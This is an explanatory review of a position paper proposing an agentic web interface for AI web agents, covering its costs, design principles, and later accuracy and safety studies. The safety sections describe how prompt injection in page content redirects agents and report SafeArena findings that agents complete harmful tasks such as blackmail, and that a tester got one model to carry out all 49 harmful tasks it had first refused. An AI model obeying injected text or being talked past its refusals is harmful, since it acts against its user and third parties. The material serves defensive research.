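# "Build the web for agents, not agents for the web": the case for an agentic web interface

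## What the paper argues and proposes

A web agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that carries out a user's task by operating websites. For example, a chatbot can suggest flights from Montreal to Boston, but a web agent can also buy the ticket on a booking site and have the details emailed to the user. Most web agents work through pages designed for people or interfaces designed for programmers. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch holds web agents back, and that researchers should help design an interface made for agents, which it calls the agentic web interface (AWI).

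"Build the web for agents, not agents for the web" is a position paper that argues for a direction of research and reports no experiments. It deliberately offers no prototype because its four authors expect the design to require many iterations and the involvement of many parties. McGill NLP's *People* page lists Xing Han Lù and Gaurav Kamath as doctoral students and Marius Mosbach as a postdoctoral researcher. All three work with the fourth author, Siva Reddy, an assistant professor at McGill University and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

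### How a web agent works

An agent works in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, such as finding every white shoe in size 10 on a shop's site and adding them all to a wishlist. The agent receives an observation, which is a description of the page open in the browser. The language model then chooses an action, such as clicking an element, typing text, going to an address, or opening or closing a tab. Automation software such as Playwright carries out the action in a real browser and returns the updated page, which becomes the next observation. The loop runs until the model marks the task as finished or reaches its step limit.

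Lù and colleagues model the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | i, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible action a at step t, given the user's intent i, the agent's observations o so far and its earlier actions. In research settings, a reward function then scores whether the final state of the site satisfies the intent.

Small things often go wrong in this loop. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a common framework for running and comparing web agents, gives the example of an agent that tries to click the "Google Search" button while the auto-complete menu is covering it. The click fails, the framework returns the error message with the next observation, and the agent has to work out that the menu, which a person would have seen, was in the way.

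The fullest form of the observation is the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's complete tree of a page's elements, including those that only affect layout. The accessibility tree is a shorter tree of the page's labelled content and controls, which browsers produce for screen readers. *WebArena* (2023), the paper that introduced a widely used benchmark of web tasks, describes it as the subset of the DOM that is relevant and useful for displaying the page's contents. A screenshot is an image of the rendered page. An agent can also bypass some or all of the page by using an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can use to get data from another or make it perform actions.

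Agents often combine these. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers, Kulikowski and More explain why with the example of a generic page element that a developer has made look and act like a button through styling and code. In the DOM, the agent finds a generic element and may not realize it is clickable. In the screenshot, it sees what looks like a button but not where the button leads.

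### What goes wrong on pages made for people

Screenshots omit some of the information on a page. For example, the sizes in a shop's collapsed drop-down menu are in the DOM but not in the screenshot, so an agent that works from screenshots alone has to guess whether the menu is worth opening. Lù and colleagues say screenshots use few tokens (a token is the unit of text, about a short word, in which a model's input and output are measured and priced). But Kulikowski and More say screenshots are slow and use many tokens, and would keep them as a backup. The two judgements probably rest on different comparisons. A screenshot uses few tokens compared with a full DOM, but the saving is much less obvious compared with a short accessibility tree.

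The DOM, by contrast, usually contains the information that matters most for the decision, but it also contains a lot of irrelevant material, such as structural tags and attributes like server-side identifiers. The model has to reread all of it at every step.

APIs avoid both problems but have others. A website's API typically offers far fewer actions than its page does, and Lù and colleagues add that it rarely lets a program manipulate something that persists from one request to the next, such as a product list that the user has already filtered and now wants to sort. Developers could add such actions, but this would take substantial rewriting that would benefit only agents. Developers may also block requests that come too fast. Some researchers have therefore built hybrid agents, which call the API where they can and click through the page where they can't, but these agents still face the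 page's problems whenever they use it.

Part of the paper's case is that web agents cause problems for websites. Serving and rendering pages takes resources, so automated visitors that load many pages can slow a site down for everyone else. Site owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. These puzzles get harder as agents get better at solving them, and they end up shutting out some people too. The older remedy is *robots.txt*, a file in which a site states which automated visitors it will accept. The authors consider it too blunt because it treats an agent that helps a disabled person use the site the same as a program that copies the whole site.

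Lù and colleagues give no traffic figures and only predict that the load will grow. Automated traffic has since grown, so they were right at least about the direction. Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, reported data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, showing that automated programs made 57.5% of requests and people 42.5%. That count includes every kind of bot, including search engines' crawlers, so it doesn't show how much of the load comes from agents doing errands for users.

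The authors' remaining complaint is about safety: an agent inside a logged-in browser may be able to reach its user's passwords and card details.

### The $40 task

Lù and colleagues illustrate the cost of bloated pages with a single task. If GPT-4.1 reads a DOM of 1 million tokens at each of 20 steps, it processes 20 million input tokens. At OpenAI's price of $2 per million, the task costs $40.

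The multiplication is right, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page confirms the price, but the assumed web page size is doubtful. The figure of a million tokens comes from De Chezelles and colleagues, who mention it as a size that raw HTML can reach, to explain why their software trims what it sends to the model. The $40 estimate assumes a page of that size at each of the 20 steps. GPT-4.1 accepts at most 1,047,576 tokens at once, so a single such page would fill 95% of the space and leave no room for the page before it.

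Measurements of the pages that agents meet in research are much lower. *Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) gives a typical range for the DOMs of modern pages. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) counts the input that models received on two benchmarks, WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow, and WebLinx, which draws on recorded sessions on real websites. *FocusAgent* (2025), a paper on trimming accessibility trees, groups the trees from WebArena tasks by size, and most fall into two clusters. The last column below applies the formula from *Build the web for agents* (20 steps at $2 per million tokens) to each measurement.

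| Source | What the model reads | Tokens per step | Cost of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Extreme DOM | 1,000,000 | $40.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Typical DOM | 10,000–100,000 | $0.40–$4.00 |
| Enomoto and colleagues | WorkArena, average input | 68,000 | $2.72 |
| Enomoto and colleagues | WebLinx, average input | 19,000 | $0.76 |
| *FocusAgent* | WebArena accessibility tree, larger cluster | about 2,200 | $0.09 |
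| *FocusAgent* | WebArena accessibility tree, smaller cluster | about 4,300 | $0.17 |

So $40 is closer to a maximum than to a typical cost, and it is about 15 times the cost calculated from the WorkArena average. All of these estimates, including the original, leave out the cost of the model's output. That cost is small for ordinary models. The agents on WorkArena wrote 366 tokens per call, which comes to about six cents over 20 steps at GPT-4.1's output price. Models that reason at length before acting would cost more, as the authors acknowledge.

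Even so, much of what agents read on a web page is wasted. WorkArena's raw pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Enomoto and colleagues had agents list the parts of a page relevant to their next action, then checked which steps failed without those parts. For the failing steps, the lists averaged about seven items.

Lù and colleagues argue that methods for trimming a page before the model reads it usually don't carry over from one website or task to another. Later evidence mostly, but not entirely, supports them. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, a model works out the next small step from a screenshot and supplies keywords for it. A short program then scores every element on the page against those keywords and keeps the best 20. In their test, the share of steps on which the agent picked the right element rose from 46.8% to 88.28%. This gain required no help from any website, but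 the test gave the agent a correct description of each small step, so it did not measure planning.

Enomoto and colleagues then timed this method and others. Their reimplementation of it, which used a large model, took 28 seconds to trim one WorkArena page. Simple programs trimmed pages in under a second, but they had to be tuned to each benchmark to maintain the agent's performance, because visible text mattered most on WebLinx while tags and attributes mattered more on WorkArena. Even the tuned program, which made each WorkArena step 2.2 times faster, kept only 84% of the original success rate.

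### The agentic web interface

Lù and colleagues define an AWI as an interface designed for agents to navigate a website. It would exist alongside the page, which serves people, and the API, which serves developers. Its designers would choose which actions to allow agents, which might be more than the API permits but fewer than a human visitor can take. The AWI would send agents a description of the site without the excess material in the DOM or the omissions of a screenshot. Lù and colleagues distinguish it from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data, chiefly because an AWI would keep track of the site's state and work the same way across websites.

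The authors argue against leaving the problem to page and API developers, who have human users to look after, or to agent developers, whose workarounds break for reasons unrelated to agents. For example, a site may move to a newer JavaScript framework, which can completely change the DOM without changing how the page looks. A site may also get a new visual design while its code stays the same, which disrupts agents that rely on screenshots. Each research group then has to repair its own workaround separately.

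In place of a blueprint they give six principles:

1. Standardized: a working group of experts from across machine learning defines the structure of the interface and the actions it supports, so that agents of different designs can use it.
2. Human-centric: agents use the interface for the benefit of people, who keep their agency, safety and privacy. A user can pause an agent in the middle of a task and change the instructions, on any site.
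3. Safe: the interface has defences against malicious agents, malicious content and catastrophic failures partway through a task.
4. Optimal representations: the agent gets enough information to solve the task and nothing it will not need. It can also specify what it wants, for example images, and at what resolution.
5. Efficient to host: the interface does not raise the total computing load of the website, even as agents multiply.
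6. Developer-friendly: the website's own developers, who will have to build and maintain the interface, can fit it to the systems they already run.

These are goals without measures or thresholds, and at least two of them look hard to satisfy together. What an agent "will not need" depends on its task, so either the agent tells the site what it is looking for, or the site prepares something general and sends too much. If the site prepares a tailored description for each visitor, it does extra computing, which the principle on hosting is meant to prevent. Letting the agent specify the type and resolution of the content partly solves this.

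### The suggestions, applied to one shopping task

The white shoes example makes the paper's concrete suggestions easier to judge. Suppose the shop keeps its size and colour filters in two collapsed menus and shows several hundred products, each with a large photograph.

To filter shoes by size and colour on a page built for humans, an agent opens the size menu, ticks 10, opens the colour menu and ticks white. That takes four steps, and the agent has to read the page at each one. Lù and colleagues propose unified higher-level actions instead. They cite an existing example in BrowserGym, an action called *goto*, which replaces the three steps of selecting the address bar, typing the address and pressing Enter. An AWI for shops might similarly offer one action that filters products by size and colour, and another that adds a product to a wishlist. "Unified" means that the same action has the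 same outcome on every shop's site, whatever the code behind it, so an agent that can use one shop can use the next. This suggestion is the hardest to standardize, because somebody has to decide what "add to wishlist" means for shops that organize their wishlists differently.

The paper proposes keeping the AWI compatible with the human page, because the user may want to watch the agent or take over. When the agent filters the shoes through the AWI, the page in the user's browser would show the same filter, and the wishlist would fill up on screen. If the user noticed that the agent had added cream-coloured shoes, they could correct this on the page itself. Developers could do this with a tool that translates actions in both directions, built on automation software such as Playwright or Selenium, and share it so that each site need not write its own.

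Lù and colleagues describe a gallery whose high-resolution images total more than 100 megabytes, with resource-heavy animations on top, none of which the agent needs. With progressive information transfer, the site would first send some of the images, either shrunk or as embeddings (lists of numbers that encode what an image shows). In the shoe shop, the agent could use small versions to rule out everything black or brown, then request larger pictures of only the few pairs that could be either white or cream, which would save the site bandwidth and the agent time.

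Finally, the shop may be busy. An agentic task queue would let the shop's developers limit how many agents use the site at once, with other agents waiting for a free slot. The queue could also spread agents over the day so that human shoppers never notice them. A wishlist can wait until three in the morning, so this task suits a queue. A user who wants the last pair in a sale would be worse off, and their agent would have an obvious reason to skip the queue and use the human page. The authors do not discuss that case.

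The paper also suggests access control, where the site restricts what an agent may see and do and can require the user's confirmation before a destructive step.

### Why machine-learning researchers

Browser makers and web developers usually develop web standards. Lù and colleagues want machine-learning researchers involved from the outset, so that support for testing, debugging and safety is built into the standard rather than added later. They discuss seven research fields that could contribute or benefit. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward.

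A model that learns by trial and error needs a fixed set of actions to try, but each framework currently defines its own. BrowserGym has actions for opening and closing tabs and for sending the user a message. Another action set from the same period has no tab actions and lets the model contact the user only to ask them to step in. What a model learns with one set does not transfer directly to the other. A common set of higher-level actions would remove that obstacle.

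The model also needs a signal of whether it succeeded. On pages built for people, providing one takes elaborate engineering, because a program has to infer from the state of the page whether the task is done. Two studies listed on Mila's *Xing Han Lu* page show how hard this is. For AgentRewardBench, experts reviewed 1,302 recorded attempts by web agents. The fixed scoring rules in common benchmarks tended to miss successes, and none of the 12 language models tested as judges was best on every benchmark. The later AgentHorizon covers long desktop tasks. Its best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 80.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and on failed attempts) in telling a completed task from a similar one that didn't match the instructions.

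In the shoe shop, if an AWI reported the contents of the wishlist in a standard form, a program could instantly check which products are on it. The program would still need to know which products should be there, and that depends on what the user meant by white. A standard interface shows clearly whether an action took effect, which helps in training. Another check would be needed for the errors that AgentHorizon tests for, where everything looks finished but the result breaks one of the user's conditions.

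The paper's stated position is milder than its title, which suggests replacing most existing research, or its abstract, which speaks of a paradigm shift. The sentence that states the position begins "Beyond designing web agents for human web interfaces" and asks researchers to be deeply involved in designing interfaces for agents as well. It doesn't ask anyone to stop working on agents for human pages, and the proposal to keep the AWI compatible with those pages assumes that they will remain in use. Lù has also continued to work on such agents. Mila lists among Lù's publications WebArena-Pro, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted web applications, which tests how well agents handle ordinary software, including the audio and video in it.

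## Safety and human control under the proposed interface

The safety argument in *Build the web for agents* starts from the fact that an agent in a logged-in browser can use the user's open accounts and any saved passwords and card details. Lù and colleagues warn that it could send harmful messages or make unauthorized purchases with the user's information. The website would have trouble telling these actions from the user's own because both come from the same browser and login.

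Calling the site's API instead is also dangerous. Many website APIs are internal, meaning developers wrote them for the site's own pages, not for outside programs. An agent with a sufficiently privileged API key (a secret code that identifies a program to the site) can skip the password prompt and two-factor check that a person would have to pass. It can also run up a large bill if nobody limits how often it calls the API.

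Lù and colleagues would restrict the agent at the interface, mainly through access control lists, a long-established security tool that states who may do what to which resource. They want lists made specifically for agents, so that an agent can have fewer rights than the person whose account it uses. For example, the agent would not see card numbers, and a privacy-preserving password manager would supply them for purchases. The user would also confirm destructive actions and could pause the agent. When the site needs to know whether it is dealing with the user or the agent, it could ask for a fingerprint or a passkey. With a passkey, once the user approves the login, their device signs a challenge from the site to prove that it holds a secret key, without revealing the key.

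### An agent asked to tidy an account

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove out-of-date addresses and an expired card from an old shopping account. The settings page, designed for humans, has a delete button beside each address and card, and a button at the bottom that deletes the whole account. An agent that misunderstands the task can click that last button. The site may then ask "Are you sure?", but the agent can click "Yes" too. An agent that uses a privileged API key instead may not get a confirmation prompt at all.

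An AWI could leave account deletion off the agent's list of actions, so the agent could not delete the account through the interface even if it misread the request. Or the AWI could allow deletion but require the user to confirm it with a passkey, so that the agent can't confirm it itself. For smaller errors, the user can pause the agent. If they see it removing their parents' address, they can stop it and tell it to keep that one.

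These safeguards apply only while an agent uses the AWI. The human website would still exist, and an agent in a logged-in browser could open the settings page and click the button to delete the account. A passkey check there would help, but a site can't ask for a fingerprint at every click, and a check at login shows only that the user was present at that moment. Lù and colleagues don't say how a site would keep agents off its human pages.

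### Mistakes by the agent

Narrower permissions help most with honest mistakes, because an agent that has misread its task has no reason to look for a way around them. Deciding which actions should require confirmation is harder. The developers of WebMCP, a draft browser feature that lets a web page register tools for an agent to call, discussed this in May 2026. Their examples, recorded in the minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), included drafting an email, which is reversible, sending it, which is not, and sending a calendar invitation, which is harder to classify because it also goes to other people. The participants considered the labels "reversible", "destructive" and "consequential", found that none fitted every case, and agreed to collect more use cases.

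Google has since adopted one of these labels in its guidance for sites that use WebMCP. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to mark a tool as consequential if it does something high-stakes or irreversible, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. In the account example, deleting the account clearly qualifies, but deleting one address probably doesn't, so an agent could wrongly delete forty addresses one at a time without ever asking the user. Asking about every address wouldn't work well either, because people who see many such requests get used to approving them. Letting users restore deleted addresses for a limited time would probably protect them better.

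Unclear tool names can lead agents to make mistakes. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from Microsoft, gives the example of a shop that offers agents a tool called "finalizeCart". An agent might call it for a user who only wants to review their cart, and end up buying the contents. Huang asks, without answering, whether the agent should be responsible for guessing wrong or the site for choosing an unclear name. The standardization the paper calls for would also improve safety here, because the agent would not have to guess if a working group had already defined what "finalize cart" does on every shop's site.

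Other mistakes involve only permitted actions, so an access list would not catch them. Jiang, Xi and colleagues at Ohio State University, the University of British Columbia and Microsoft Research give an example in their 2026 position paper, *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*. A user wanted hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to several museums, but an agent working by clicks used the length of a single route through all the museums. The answer looked plausible but was wrong.

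Their remedy is the typed action, a function whose inputs, outputs and effects the site or another developer declares in advance. They call their version a web verb. An agent writes a short program out of verbs, so a person or another program can read the calculation before trusting the result. Each call can also carry:

- preconditions, which must hold before the action runs
- postconditions, which must hold afterwards
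- policy tags, which mark the rules that apply to the action
- logging hooks, which let software record what happened

A verb that deletes an address might have the precondition that no pending order uses that address, and the postcondition that the account has exactly one fewer address. If the agent's program asked for something else, the check would fail and the agent could stop after one error. Jiang and colleagues completed more than a hundred tasks with a prototype, but they list security and permissions as an open problem. Nobody has yet worked out how to write real consent rules and site policies as conditions that a program can check.

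### Misuse by the user

An access list does much less to stop a user who wants to do harm. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents comply with such users. Lù is one of its three joint first authors. The benchmark has 250 harmful tasks, covering misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias, each paired with a similarly worded safe task. The agents worked on copies of a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system.

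The headline result has GPT-4o completing 34.7% of the harmful tasks, but the paper's conclusion puts it at 22.8%, against 34.4% of the safe tasks. The higher figure seems to come from the language model that judged the recordings, which was also GPT-4o. It matches 52 of the 150 harmful tasks that the authors wrote by hand before using a model to help draft the rest. It can't be a share of all 250 harmful tasks, since 86 would be 34.4% and 87 would be 34.8%. So 22.8% is probably the right figure for the whole benchmark.

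Newer models have replaced all five that Tur and colleagues tested, so neither figure describes current agents. The benchmark's design is still relevant to the AWI. Tur and colleagues gave the agents every permission that a task required. In one pair of tasks, the agent writes to a shop's owner through the contact form. It thanks the owner for a discount in the safe version and blackmails the owner in the harmful one. Both versions use the same action, so a list of permitted actions that included it would allow both.

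To separate the two, somebody has to judge the content. The site can do this for messages and posts, as many sites already do for people. The agent's developer is often in a better position, because the agent receives the whole request and the site receives only the resulting actions. Tur and colleagues suggest screening requests before they reach the agent, but expect some users to get past the screen. Refusals were not dependable either. In one test, a human tester got Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious agent in the study, to carry out all 49 harmful tasks it had first refused.

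An AWI could add a limit on scale, such as a cap on how many messages an agent may send in an hour, and a log that ties those messages to an account. It could also increase harm. Tur and colleagues found that the potential for harm generally rose with an agent's ability, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the exception. An interface that makes agents better at errands would presumably make them better at harassment too, unless they refuse to take part in it.

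### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in content an agent reads, to make the agent follow someone other than its user. Web agents are vulnerable because the model reads the page and picks its next action in the same step, and a single shop page can mix the shop's own text with reviews, sellers' listings and advertisements.

Typed actions alone don't prevent content on a site from misdirecting an agent. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reliable function can return unreliable content. An agent that has to summarize reviews must read them. If a review leads it to add a product to the cart, the call is well formed and the site executes it correctly, even though the user never asked to buy anything. An access list would stop this only if someone had written it specifically for that task.

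Piet and colleagues propose that the agent finish its plan before it reads anything untrusted. The model writes a complete program from the user's request and the documentation of the site's typed actions. A simple interpreter then runs the program on the live site. Content from the site can supply values and determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. In the account example, the program might fetch the saved addresses and delete those the user hasn't used for two years. It contains no call that deletes the account, so nothing written on the site can add one. If a step needs judgement, such as deciding whether a review is negative, the program passes the text to a separate model that has no tools and can only return a value of a declared type.

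Planning ahead is a stronger safety argument for an agentic web interface (AWI) than access lists are. With an AWI, a model can plan a task in typed actions before it sees the page, as long as those actions cover everything the task needs. It can't do this with clicks, because a click's effect depends on what is on the page.

To see how many tasks would allow this, six annotators reviewed 860 tasks from WebArena. They judged that 699 (81%) needed only a fixed program, that the other 161 also needed a model to interpret some content, and that none required the agent to change its plan in response to what it read. The annotators were judging what would be possible with complete and trustworthy interfaces, and they didn't run an agent. Real interfaces are much less complete. The forum in WebArena, for example, has an API that supports only 33% of its 129 tasks. WebArena's tasks also state their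 goal up front, whereas people may well ask an agent to read their email and deal with whatever comes up. Piet and colleagues accept that their method can't do that safely.

Many of the same researchers then built such an agent, called Baya. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares Baya with two agents that choose each action after reading the result of the previous one. One of these uses only web pages, and the other uses pages and APIs. The paper measures how many tasks the agents complete on a corrected version of WebArena, and tests them against injection attacks on the WASP benchmark.

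| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages only | 25.5% | 55.1% | 60 seconds |
| Pages and APIs | 16.2% | 66.7% | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 0% | 77.8% | 327 seconds |

The middle row is relevant to the AWI. Fewer injections succeeded when the agent had access to APIs, but about one in six still worked. They stopped only when the agent also planned first. Baya, which plans first, took almost four times as long as the agent with pages and APIs.

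No website had to cooperate for this result, because Chow and colleagues wrote the typed interfaces by hand, combining each site's existing API with scripts that operate its pages. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a defence that needs no new interface. Software replaces the untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders before the agent sees them. If the task depends on the hidden text, a separate model reads it and returns only a simple value, such as a number, a date or a yes. When Chow and colleagues tried this on the code-hosting site, no injection succeeded either, but the agent was slower than Baya and its task completion rate was 17.6 percentage points lower. A typed interface therefore looks like a good way to get this kind of safety, but not the only one.

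Even if the program plans first, a dishonest seller might still affect which headphones it picks, because choosing headphones is part of the task. Chow and colleagues exclude such cases from their security claim. They also assume that the website itself is honest. Piet and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that site owners would damage their own reputations by attacking their users, which is reasonable for a large shop but less so for a site the user has just found. The WebMCP developers acknowledge in their security considerations, which Jones (2025) quoted on a W3C mailing list, that nothing guarantees a tool will do what the site's description of it says, so the description can mislead an agent. Google advises people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly says otherwise (Chrome for Developers, 2026), but the site writes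 the label too.

### Who sets the permissions

Lù and colleagues want users to set the permission levels for agents on their own accounts when they propose access lists, but in discussing AI safety research they want safety researchers to choose the lists according to the task and the sensitivity of the site. Under either arrangement, the website's developers would also have a say, because they decide which actions the interface offers.

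The WebMCP developers have run into the same problem in practice, and in December 2025 they discussed whether the browser should ask for the user's consent, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025). A browser can apply one rule to every site. But if the site and the agent ask as well, the user gets the same question twice, and a malicious site could exploit people's trust in browser dialogues if its own wording appears in them. One participant worried that a browser extension acting as the agent could leave out the consent check. Another thought the specification could make consent mandatory.

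At a meeting in February, participants discussed letting a site restrict which agents may use its tools, since finance and health companies may have legal reasons to do so (W3C, 2026). One participant suggested that the restriction might belong in the browser settings that employers control.

Under Google's current guidance, the site labels its consequential tools, the agent or browser asks the user for confirmation, and the user answers. Chrome for Developers describes consent across these parties as still under discussion, and W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that the outside security and privacy reviews of WebMCP were unfinished in August 2026. This arrangement relies heavily on the site's labels, and sites have their own interests. A subscription service could label cancelling as consequential and renewing as routine, so a user who relied on the labels would have to confirm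 a cancellation but might never hear about a renewal.

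## Whether a purpose-built interface makes agents more accurate and cheaper

Lù and colleagues expect an AWI to improve agents' performance and significantly cut their computing costs. Three later studies test parts of that claim. One compares ordinary shop pages with interfaces the shops provide for agents, another adds tools to agents that can already use the page, and the third uses software on the agent's side to tidy up the page.

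### Four routes into the same shops

The closest test comes from the University of Mannheim. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 real product offers and gave agents 91 shopping tasks. In some tasks the agent had to find every offer for a particular processor, in others the cheapest suitable product, and in others it had to fill a cart and check out. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and they reached the shops by four routes:

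- Pages: the agent reads the accessibility tree of each ordinary page, clicks links and fills in forms.
- MCP: each shop offers tools for searching, managing the cart and checking out, but names them and formats its results in its own way.
- NLWeb: each shop answers requests in ordinary language, such as "laptops under $1000 with 16GB RAM", and all the shops return results in one shared format. The cart and checkout still work through MCP tools.
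- Pre-crawled search: a search engine copies the text of all four shops' pages in advance. The agent searches the copy and never opens the shops, but it has ready-made functions for the cart and checkout.

Steiner and colleagues scored the answers by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of returned products that are correct) and R is recall (the share of correct products that the agent returned). If four products match a request and the agent returns five, three of them correct, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The results below are averages over the four models.

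| Route | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Pre-crawled search | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

Agents did worst on ordinary pages by every measure, and the gap was much wider for cost and time than for accuracy. Still, a task on ordinary pages cost an average of $0.32 with GPT-4.1, far below the $40 estimate.

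MCP and NLWeb used the same kind of search and differed mainly in whether the shops shared a format, so comparing them gives a rough test of the paper's principle of standardization. The shared format roughly halved token use but raised F1 by only 0.01. The savings varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 went from about 232,000 tokens to 46,000 and GPT-5 used about half as many, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini used almost as many as before. Four formats may be few enough for a model to handle without losing much accuracy.

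Accuracy depended heavily on the task. When the request named a clear product, agents scored 0.77 with pages and between 0.90 and 0.92 with the other three routes. On vague requests, such as compact keyboards suited to working remotely on a laptop, they scored 0.63 with pages, 0.59 with MCP and 0.66 with NLWeb. The gap between pages and MCP was wider for GPT-5, which scored 0.78 with pages and 0.65 with MCP. A likely reason is that browsing shows an agent what a shop stocks, while a search tool returns only what the agent thought to ask for. On cart and checkout tasks, the only perfect score came from GPT-4.1 on ordinary pages. GPT-5 scored 0.64 on the same pages, which lowered the average for pages.

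The routes differed in more than their interfaces. The page agent used each shop's ordinary text search, while the others searched by embeddings, which can match a request to a product described in different words. A shop could put better search on its human pages too, which might close some of the accuracy gap. The page agent also worked without screenshots, although Steiner and colleagues left them out because they had lowered scores in earlier tests. The gap of 0.08 to 0.10 in F1 therefore probably overstates what the interface itself contributed.

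Agents would make some mistakes with any interface. Steiner and colleagues classified 729 products that agents had wrongly returned through MCP, NLWeb or pre-crawled search. About a quarter fitted the request in general but failed a specific requirement, such as memory size. In several cases an agent treated "more than" as "equal to". An AWI could show the memory size clearly, but the model would still have to compare it with what the user asked for.

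Pre-crawled search did best on average, which weakens the case for the AWI because the search itself needed no help from the shops. However, a site can block the crawler, and a copy of a page soon goes out of date if prices or stock change. Somebody also has to supply the functions for the cart and checkout.

A shop could also improve the page it already has. Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, built two versions of a prototype shop with the same products, prices and checkout. The agent-ready version added machine-readable product data, labels on more of the controls, and buttons whose code states the product and its stock. Over 300 runs with three models, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 49.3% to 89.3%, and the average number of steps fell from 9.31 to 6.49. If partly successful runs also count, the rise is smaller, from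 78% to 91.3%. Part of the gain came from giving the agent more information, because the agent-ready version also had evidence pages and clearer product information that the ordinary version lacked. Five tasks on one prototype are too few to give a reliable size for the gain, but the experiment suggests that a shop can help agents a good deal without a separate interface.

### Tools written by people and tools written by models

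*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and Pennsylvania State University, examines agents that can use both the page and a set of tools. It tested three existing agent frameworks on WebArena, each with and without its tools, using five models. Hybrid-Agent uses APIs that people wrote for the websites, an average of 437 per site. SkillWeaver and WALT use tools that language models wrote after trying out the sites, an average of 88 and 8 per site, respectively. The table shows the share of tasks completed by GPT-5, the strongest of the five models.

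| Framework | Who wrote the tools | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | People | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 39.2% | 37.4% |
| WALT | GPT-5 mini | 52.9% | 50.9% |

The human-written APIs helped all five models, by 12 to 20 percentage points. Model-written tools reliably helped an agent only when its model was clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5 write new tools for one SkillWeaver site and one WALT site. GPT-5 gained about one point from its own tools, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano gained about 8 points on one site and 12 on the other.

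WALT without any tools also did better than Hybrid-Agent with hundreds of them. Hybrid-Agent gives the model the DOM and the accessibility tree as one long text with the end cut off, whereas WALT gives it a simplified DOM and a screenshot. The frameworks differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the three-point lead to this alone. But when Lou and colleagues gave Hybrid-Agent screenshots, its success without tools rose on both sites they tried, so what the model is shown accounts for at least part of the difference.

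The framework may also matter more than the interface in other settings. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP with ordinary command-line tools on a single software task that involved no websites. Its cost comparison between the two interfaces was inconclusive, but costs differed by a factor of 5 to 28 between groups of agent frameworks. Agents stuck to the MCP tools attached for them in only 6 of 21 runs, so a site that builds an AWI can't assume that agents will use it.

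Tools generally increased token use in all three of Lou and colleagues' frameworks. The increase was largest in Hybrid-Agent, which has to search a huge library of APIs and also took more steps. In the Mannheim shops, by contrast, agents with MCP used 42% fewer tokens than agents that browsed pages. This is probably because the Mannheim agents used a small set of tools instead of the page, while Lou and colleagues' agents had tools in addition to the page. An AWI would then save money only if it had a short list of actions that covered enough of the site that agents rarely needed the page.

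Lou and colleagues recommend small, predictable actions that agents can combine, such as a plain search, over tools that try to do a whole job, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale. SkillWeaver had many tools of the second kind, and agents never called a large portion of its tools. This advice also favours the separate filter and wishlist actions suggested for the shoe shop, which leave the agent to decide which shoes count as white.

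Lù and colleagues briefly mention the hope that coding agents could build AWIs, which would make them easier for websites to adopt. The poor results for model-written tools may not apply to this case, because the models that wrote them worked from outside the site. SkillWeaver's model, for example, tried tasks on the finished pages and saved useful sequences of clicks as functions. These functions still depended on the page's layout, and they often identified a button by a description that matched several elements. A coding agent used by the website itself could read the source code and write functions that act on the site's own systems, and the site's developers could test them.

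The study can't show how well that would work. The human-written tools were also the ones connected to the sites' own systems, so either human authorship or that access could explain their success. Access seems more likely, since Lou and colleagues credit the reliability of those APIs and the range of functions they cover.

A website might not have to give every agent executable tools, either. When Lou and colleagues turned SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions, GPT-5 did better than it had with the functions or with no help. The instructions let it skip or change a step that didn't fit, which it can't do inside a fixed function. GPT-5 nano, however, did better with the functions.

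### Tidying the page on the agent's side

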